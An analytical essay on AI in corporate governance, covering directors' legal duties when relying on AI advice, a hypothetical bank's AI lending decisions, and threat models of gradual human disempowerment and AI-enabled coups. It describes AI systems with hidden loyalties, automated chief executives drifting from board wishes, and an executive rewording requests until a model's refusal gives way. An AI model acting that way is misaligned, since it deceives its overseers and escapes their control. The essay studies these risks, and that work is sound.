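Suppose the retailer's AI sends the directors a forty-page case for Portugal. The AI isn't an officer, an employee or a person. A summary of past sales might count as a company record, but a forecast of Portuguese demand hardly would. If the finance chief or a consultant checks the case and presents it as their own report, it easily fits the statute. Boards therefore have a legal reason to receive AI advice through a human, even if that human changes nothing in it.

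Directors' reliance on a document must be reasonable and in good faith, according to H2O's legal casebook *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023). They would struggle to show either if they knew that the person named on the cover had not read the document. Faegre Drinker (2026) advises boards to ask about their advisers' competence and conflicts of interest. For an AI adviser, they could ask how well it has forecast sales in new markets and whether its supplier gains from what it recommends.

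Losing this protection would not by itself make the directors liable. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves and acted honestly in the company's interest. The State of Delaware explains that judges step in only when directors depart drastically from what a careful person in their position would do, and that charters may shield directors from paying damages for carelessness. In the best-known example, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent because they had approved the company's sale in about two hours, after a twenty-minute talk and without reading the agreement. A board that adopted a chatbot's strategy that quickly would invite comparison with Trans Union's.

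Directors must also oversee what they delegate. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) lists failure of oversight as a separate topic. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to them, and may not knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, over a fatal listeria outbreak, because he had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

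No court seems to have applied this to AI agents. By analogy, a board whose company lets agents make payments or refuse customers should know which agents can do so, who hears about failures, and who can switch the agents off. EY's survey suggests that few organizations could show all three. But a plaintiff has to prove bad faith, and a poor monitoring system is usually not enough to prove it.

### One bank, two decisions

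A hypothetical banking group has a Delaware parent and a consumer-lending business in Germany. An AI system scores 200,000 loan applications a year, and the bank refuses 30,000 of them, nearly always following the score. Under SCHUFA, each of those scores is probably an automated decision, so the bank needs one of the three exceptions and must provide the safeguards.

Another AI system drafts the bank's new lending strategy. It recommends dropping loans below €1,500, which 40,000 people take out each year, and lowering the maximum acceptable default risk from 10% to 8%, which would exclude another 12,000 applicants. The directors discuss the draft and adopt it unchanged.

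| | Loan refusals | Lending strategy |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose a loan each year (invented) | 30,000 | 52,000 |
| Individual right to an explanation | Yes | Only for those who apply and are refused |
| Human review | Of the refusal | Of a later refusal, but not of the strategy |
| High-risk under the AI Act from December 2027 | Yes | Probably not |
| Main outside checks | Applicants, courts and data regulators | Shareholders and bank supervisors |

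The 12,000 formally keep their rights. Any one of them can insist that a person review her case, but if her risk really is 9%, the reviewer can only confirm that the limit is 8%. The 40,000 have even less to contest, because the bank no longer offers the loan and so never refuses them.

The Commission's examples suggest that the strategy system would escape the high-risk rules. They exclude customer segmentation, pricing simulations and the monitoring of existing loans from those rules, as long as these don't assess an individual's creditworthiness, on the grounds that simulations and segmentation come earlier in the chain. But under the draft guidelines, several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences individual decisions. If the strategy system sent the new 8% limit straight to the scoring system, the two together could be high-risk. If the board votes on the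 limit and an employee types it in, there is a stronger case for treating the strategy system as separate, although the same applicants would be refused loans either way.

Bank strategy is also regulated. Directors owe duties to the company, and European Banking Authority guidelines make a bank's management body responsible for approving its credit-risk strategy. Supervisors can question a strategy before it does any damage, while a rejected applicant can object only afterward. Discrimination law may also apply to a policy that mainly disadvantages one ethnic group, even if nobody intended that effect.

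This is a good reply about the bank's safety, but supervisors mostly protect depositors and the financial system, and directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Neither gives the 40,000 a way to present their case. Even shareholders have trouble using those duties to challenge a bad lending policy. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages, because the duty of oversight does not make directors liable for misjudging business risk.

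Customers had no say in lending strategy when people wrote it either, so the gap predates AI. But under the SCHUFA ruling, who really made a decision matters only when the decision concerns an individual. If the directors adopt the AI's strategy unchanged every year, nothing in Article 22 or section 141 requires the bank to tell its customers.

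## What each path would mean for human control

Humans can lose control of a company even if it obeys all of these laws. If AI takes over work from the bottom of the hierarchy up, the directors keep their votes but may have no staff left to bring them bad news or refuse an order. If the directors come to defer to an AI adviser, the company may keep all its employees while nobody in the boardroom decides anything of substance. Several writers on AI risk have described where one of these paths could lead. Because nobody has seen the futures they describe, their conclusions are only as reliable as their premises, some of which fit what firms do now much better than others.

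### A firm that empties from the bottom

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give the bottom-up path its fullest description. They call it "pyramid replacement", because a large office-based firm has many junior staff and few senior ones. They expect six stages:

1. The firm hires fewer entry-level staff.
2. Entry-level hiring ends, and hiring for other junior posts shrinks.
3. Layoffs remove the remaining entry-level staff, and AI begins to affect management.
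4. AI does almost every job in the firm.
5. Only the top executives remain, and they direct a huge number of AI agents.
6. At a few firms, the board replaces the executives as well, which leaves no human employees.

Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee, for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. In the early stages, they expect few firms to dismiss everyone on the day it goes on sale. Most would recruit less, then wait for a recession or a bad quarter before announcing layoffs. The process pauses at stage five because, they remark, the top executives are the people making the decision.

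Drago and Laine's prediction depends on three premises. The first is that AI will be able to do each layer's work better and more cheaply than the people in it. The second is that AI will reach the lower layers first, which they expect because work that takes longer to complete, or is harder to judge, is harder to train AI for. The third is that firms that keep their people will lose to rivals that replace them with AI.

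How hard competition bites depends on the size of the saving. If junior pay makes up 10% of a grocery chain's costs, cutting it by 80% lowers total costs by 8%. A rival that earns 3 cents on each dollar of sales could not match the resulting prices for long. If junior pay makes up only 2% of the costs of a law firm with a 35% margin, the saving is 1.6%, and the partners could go on training juniors for decades if they wanted to. (These figures are invented.)

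Drago and Laine concede that regulation, unions, skeptical investors or weak competition could slow the process. Some jobs are easier to automate than others at the same level of seniority, so each department may have its own pyramid. Senior people in some industries may keep their jobs because of their prestige and personal relationships. Drago and Laine call stage six their most speculative stage, and think that taste, local knowledge and long-range planning might keep humans ahead of AI as chief executives for years.

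A bigger problem is that the stages are defined by jobs, and junior jobs can disappear, as they do at stages one and two, without AI taking over any decisions. Authority becomes relevant at stage three, where Drago and Laine expect AI agents to do better work when junior staff don't interrupt them. A firm that believed this would have a reason to stop requiring staff to approve the agents' work, as well as to cut jobs.

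Entry-level work also trains the people who later run the company. Suppose a firm promotes people to manager after eight years and to executive after twenty. If it stops hiring graduates in 2027, it will first run short of new managers in 2035 and of new executives in 2047, when whoever made the decision has probably retired. The shortage does no harm if AI manages well by then, but if AI turns out to need close supervision, the firm will lack people trained to provide it and can't hire them from rivals that stopped hiring graduates in the same year. The firm could keep training juniors as insurance, but it would pay the full cost and competitors could hire them away.

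### Fewer people to say no

The executives who remain at stage five have more control over the firm than any executive has now. They have no subordinates who could withhold information, which is what the top managers in Pinsonneault and Kraemer's work wanted. But they also lose the subordinates who tell them things they never thought to ask about and occasionally refuse to do what they want. In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher counts employees who refuse unethical tasks or alert the public among the "implicit guardrails" that full automation would remove.

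Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this argument furthest in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers who might not cooperate. AI that surpassed the best human experts could replace those people, and leaders have both the authority and the incentive to demand that it obey them. A very small group could then seize a state without persuading anyone else to help. They also warn of AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone, and of leaders with exclusive access to the most capable systems.

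Forethought's paper on coups includes a scenario that begins as an ordinary management dispute. An AI company is building a system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but management objects that this would hurt productivity. The system therefore carries out any legal order, which could include building a hidden loyalty into its successor. Nobody in the scenario intends to remove a safeguard against coups. Forethought stresses that its scenarios all require AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, and that most also require governments and armies to deploy such AI widely.

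An ordinary firm that replaces employees with AI would lose some of its protection against executive misconduct. Suppose an executive needs ten employees' help to hide a loss from auditors, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting her. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If layoffs mean she needs only three people's help, it falls to about 27%. If copies of a single AI model do all the work, they will probably all refuse or all comply, so ten copies offer about as much protection as one.

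A developer could train the model to refuse such orders 99% of the time, which would make it more reliable than the ten employees. But the executive can open a new conversation and reword her request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, she would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. A human accountant would remember the first attempt and might mention it to a colleague. A firm could regain some of that protection by sending every refusal to its audit committee, in a record that the executive can't edit.

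Somebody also has to decide which orders the AI should refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to follow the law, let independent groups test them, and check them for secret loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. They also see why leaders would resist, since it is hard to trust an AI that overrules its commander in an unclear case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers the same question for weapons, where human disobedience is valuable as a last safeguard. It suggests that perhaps nobody should build a system that is too dangerous to be allowed to disobey.

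### From management assistant to chief executive

In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), technology companies first sell "management assistants" that study a firm's cash flows, messages and personal relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives, and firms that don't use it fall behind.

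The most automated firms make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Critch calls the result a "production web", a network of companies that can run without input from anyone outside it. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers are harmed. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to stop. They then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

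The ending is extreme, but the step that bears on advice comes much earlier, and Critch described it in the discussion that followed his post. At first, an automated chief executive meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The directors find that the meetings slow the company down, so they tell it to go ahead without them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to slow down too, but they never reach an agreement.

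Rival companies can face a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to keep board reviews. Suppose two retailers each earn $10 million a year while both boards hold weekly reviews. If only one drops its reviews, it earns $13 million and its slower rival earns $5 million. If both drop them, each earns $8 million, because their chief executives make trade-offs that the directors would have stopped. Each company earns more without reviews whatever its rival does, so both boards drop them. An agreement to keep the reviews would make both companies richer, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree.

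In 2023 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra called the end point, a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions, the "obsolescence regime". She set out to think ahead to it in *What we're doing here*, the first post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. In that regime, people would rather give any task to an AI than to a person, and a company or army that relied on human decision-makers would lose to one that didn't. A human chief executive might keep her job, but she couldn't disregard the AI's advice without losing the company.

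Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how people could reach Cotra's regime in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). AI first handles emails and administration, the pace of business rises to match it, and people entrust more critical decisions to it to keep up. Eventually, switching the systems off would cut off people's livelihoods. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the same point about firms that want to keep some discretion but can't do so and stay competitive. The route in *Superintelligence Strategy* begins with clerical work rather than the boardroom, so both paths could lead to Cotra's regime.

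All these arguments depend on the assumption that people who ignore AI lose out to competitors who use it. That is plausible for prices and stock orders, where a firm makes thousands of decisions a day and small differences add up. It is much less plausible for strategy. Suppose two boards each make twenty acquisitions in a decade, and the one that follows AI has a 35% chance of getting each one wrong, while the other has a 40% chance. There is still a 43% chance that the board ignoring AI makes no more mistakes than its rival. If AI cut the error rate to 20%, that chance would fall to about 11%, and the pressure to follow AI would be hard to resist. The TASTE results suggest that a lead of that size in choosing goals is some way off.

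Directors may defer to AI long before the evidence justifies it, out of fear of standing out. A director who loses money on a plan that AI recommended and every competitor followed can explain the loss more easily than one who lost money by backing her own judgment.

### When rivals hear the same advice

AI can also narrow a decision before the board considers it. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), by Alexandra Dobra-Kiel of the Serviceplan marketing group, calls this "frame compression". Teams used to spend days arguing over what a problem was. AI produces a plausible definition in minutes, but criticizing that definition takes as long as before, so anyone who wants to reopen the question now seems to be causing a delay. A person may rigorously examine three options without asking whether they are the right ones to consider.

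Dobra-Kiel's second worry is "frame convergence" across firms. Companies that use the same models may organize different data in the same way, miss the same things and make mistakes at the same time.

Convergence can even turn good advice into bad advice. Suppose new retailers in Portugal would share $60 million in profit, before an entry cost of $20 million each. A single entrant would net $40 million. If the same model recommends Portugal to five retailers as the best prospect and they all enter, each earns $12 million and loses $8 million after the entry cost. A better model would account for the other entrants, but it would then have to send some clients elsewhere, and those clients would want to know why they weren't sent to Portugal.

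This is an opinion article with no measurements of either effect. In experiments, Park found rigidity, which supports the worry, while Doshi and colleagues found inconsistency, which would give rivals different answers. But inconsistent rankings of the same three countries would still leave out the other thirty-seven. Rivals have also long hired the same few consultancies, so part of the problem predates AI. AI lowers the price, so a company that could never have afforded a strategy consultant can now get much the same analysis as its largest competitor.

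Dobra-Kiel thinks better prompts don't solve the problem, because they mostly refine a search within the frame the AI has already adopted. She wants leaders to question the problem before they ask for answers. The retailer's directors could each write down five countries, with reasons, before anyone opened the AI's report. That would take an afternoon and leave a record of what the AI's list had displaced.

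### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the general argument, which they call "gradual disempowerment". In their view, economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. Where the systems already reward harmful behavior, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively. Drift in one system worsens drift in the others, as when rich companies buy political influence. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not be able to keep themselves alive.

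The implicit mechanism is the less familiar of the two. The imaginary retailer treats its shop staff tolerably partly because its two hundred shops can't open if all the staff stay at home. The staff's power comes from the company's need for them, not from a statute or vote, so they lose it when the company no longer needs them.

The bottom-up path first destroys this mechanism, the leverage staff have because the company needs their work. A strike by refund clerks has little effect on a company whose software pays refunds, but its directors and shareholders can still vote, and their votes still decide things. On the advice-first path, staff can still strike, leak or work slowly, but the explicit mechanism, voting, weakens. Directors still vote, but the AI supplies the options and the reasons for choosing between them, and shareholders who want to question a plan may use a similar AI to read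 it.

The argument doesn't depend on which path comes first. Kulveit and colleagues' third step requires only that organizations rely less on people, whether that begins with clerks or with directors. Critch makes the same point by telling his story three ways. In the second version, coding assistants replace engineers before management software arrives, and in the third, banks automate themselves instead of losing the business. All three versions end in the same disaster because competition rewards faster production, whichever jobs AI takes over first.

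The order does matter to anyone who hopes to prevent the ending, because it determines who still has power halfway through and so who could stop the process.

A common objection is that comparative advantage, which Simon relied on in 1960, will always leave people some work, and with it some leverage. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he accepts the principle but thinks the cost of dealing with people could outweigh the gain. If a person's help is worth $4 an hour to an automated firm, and contracts, supervision and correcting her mistakes cost it $6, the firm won't hire her even if she works for free. It's unclear whether those costs would be so high, since AI could also make people easier to employ.

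### Would a loyal AI desert its board?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the production web soon after Critch published it. He argued that if every company's AI really wanted to benefit its shareholders, the companies would still automate completely, join the same network of trades and produce as much as they could, but they would then hand the proceeds to their owners. Competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why they would stop giving people the benefit. If oxygen were running out, a loyal chief executive would tell the board. Christiano suspected that the AI systems in the story were disloyal, in which case the remedy is ordinary alignment research.

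Critch replied that loyalty comes in degrees. If there is a 99.99% chance that the board would endorse any given decision, the chance that it would endorse all of the next 10,000 is about 37%, and for a million decisions it is practically zero. That is true, but most of the mismatches would be small, such as a refund that the directors would have declined, and somebody could correct them. They would cause a disaster only if most of them pushed in the same direction or one of them did irreparable damage.

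His other reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on any AI being disloyal. The boards tell their chief executives to stop consulting them. Each AI follows its instructions, and the failure is that the boards could not reach an agreement with each other. Christiano thought that companies could protect human values while losing very little efficiency. Critch agreed about the long run but feared that, early on, firms with no aim beyond growth would quickly outcompete the others. Another participant pointed out that AI systems loyal to different boards could negotiate the missing agreement for them. That seems reasonable to hope for with two retailers, but less certain with thousands of companies in countries that distrust each other.

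The exchange leaves out people who own nothing. An AI that served the bank's shareholders perfectly would still have no reason to restore the small loans that 40,000 customers used to take out. Drago and Laine worry mainly about this case, which they compare to states that live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Davidson and colleagues think a coup is possible even if people solve alignment, because an obedient AI can obey the wrong person.

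Alignment helps much more when directors defer to an AI adviser than when executives replace their staff with AI. Directors who defer to an adviser aligned with their goals lose some authority but may still get what they would have chosen. Executives who replace their staff with equally faithful AI remove the last people who might have refused an order, and the AI's faithfulness means it would not refuse in their place.

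### How much time, and how much resistance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any of this will happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organizations take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology, however fast the technology improves. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Much of an organization's knowledge is also unwritten, so each one has to learn for itself how to use AI.

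Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Critch that having a person approve every AI decision either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to something faster and less safe. But they regard this as an extreme form of control, with many other options between it and no control. Companies can audit a system before and during use, monitor it and step in when something looks odd, give it only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it at a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying and controlling what AI does, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

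The experienced Claude Code users who switched from approving each step to interrupting the agent are consistent with this. EY's survey is less reassuring because it found that few organizations had such controls over most of their agents.

On their account, competition needn't ruin safety either. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and airlines all raced to cut corners until regulation made companies bear the cost of accidents. A regulator could likewise require both rival retailers to review their automated chief executives, which would give each retailer $10 million instead of $8 million without a private deal. Critch anticipates such regulation in his third version, where countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and stricter countries give in or fall behind. The regulator's power therefore depends on how easily a company can move. It would have less power over a trading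 firm, which can take its customers abroad, than over a supermarket chain, which can't.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their claims. They describe what they consider the median outcome and don't try to predict anything beyond it. They also concede that one very large company could do catastrophic damage before its carelessness put it out of business.

Their figures on AI use date from 2024 and are now too low, but the friction they describe persists. In September 2026, Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* still described a "messy middle" as very plausible, in which AI improves but companies take longer to connect it to their data, systems and security. Cotra expects faster change. She told 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at any job they can do remotely from a computer. AI that good could presumably do much of the redesigning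 that took factory owners forty years.

Slow adoption delays delegation more than advice, because only delegation has to wait for those connections. It therefore does much less to preserve human control over boardroom decisions than over refunds.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people won't passively accept disempowerment, and that Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that speeds it up but hardly any that slows it down. People who feel that something threatens their freedom often fight to restore it. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Countries also differ, so Europe's labor protections and China's political controls would lead to different outcomes. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become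 strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before that AI exists.

People resist only when they know they have lost something. Layoffs at stage three would put many people in that position, including many skilled professionals who are good at organizing. A hiring freeze would affect fewer people in this way, because the applicants it shuts out are scattered and never worked for the firm. When directors defer to AI advice, almost no one knows they have lost anything. Jedlička's objection is therefore serious for the later stages of pyramid replacement but rather weak for the advice-first path.

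The timing of resistance also matters. A strike works while the company still needs the strikers, and Forethought warns that a government with enough AI workers could ignore one. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting success, that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at, and that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He gives reasons to expect a more turbulent transition but doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed.

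### What people would notice and could undo

| | Bottom-up path | Advice-first path |
|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to notice | Job applicants, dismissed staff, customers and regulators | Perhaps a director or two |
| What leaves a record | Permissions, software logs and layoffs | Chat histories and board papers, if anyone keeps them |
| What it takes to reverse | Rehiring and retraining people and rebuilding their procedures | Directors who stop deferring and can still judge without the AI |
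| Who can still say no | Executives, directors and owners | Employees at every level, and directors on paper |
| Who gains power | The few people who command the AI | Whoever shapes the adviser's output, or possibly nobody |

The bottom-up path is easier to see but harder to undo. A retailer knows when it closed its refund department, but it would need months to hire and train new clerks, and years to replace the regional managers that some of the old clerks would have become. Its leaders can still order the department rebuilt, but they have lost the staff who would be first to notice if things went wrong.

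The advice-first path may be hard to reverse, even though the directors could close the chatbot tomorrow. They may not know that they have been deferring to it, and they may have lost the habit of working out options for themselves, much as recruiters with the better AI looked less carefully at applications. Outsiders can't help much, because the organization chart doesn't show discretion moving to an adviser, just as it didn't show discretion moving to the designers of benefits software.

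Each path leaves a safeguard that the other removes. If a firm automates only its lower levels, executives who think for themselves can rein in the AI. If only the executives defer to AI, employees can object to a foolish plan or carry it out so slowly that someone reconsiders. But surveys suggest that delegation at the bottom and advice at the top began at about the same time. An executive who has lost her managers to automation has fewer people to consult, so she has more reason to ask the AI and will hear fewer complaints about its answers. A company could reach that position through changes as ordinary as automating refunds to save money and using AI to improve board briefings.

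Directors could test how much their managers have come to depend on AI. For one decision a year, they could have managers draw up the options before anyone consults the AI. They could also turn off the staffing system for a month and see whether the regional managers can still write a plan. If none of them can, the board's right to switch the system off gives it very little control.
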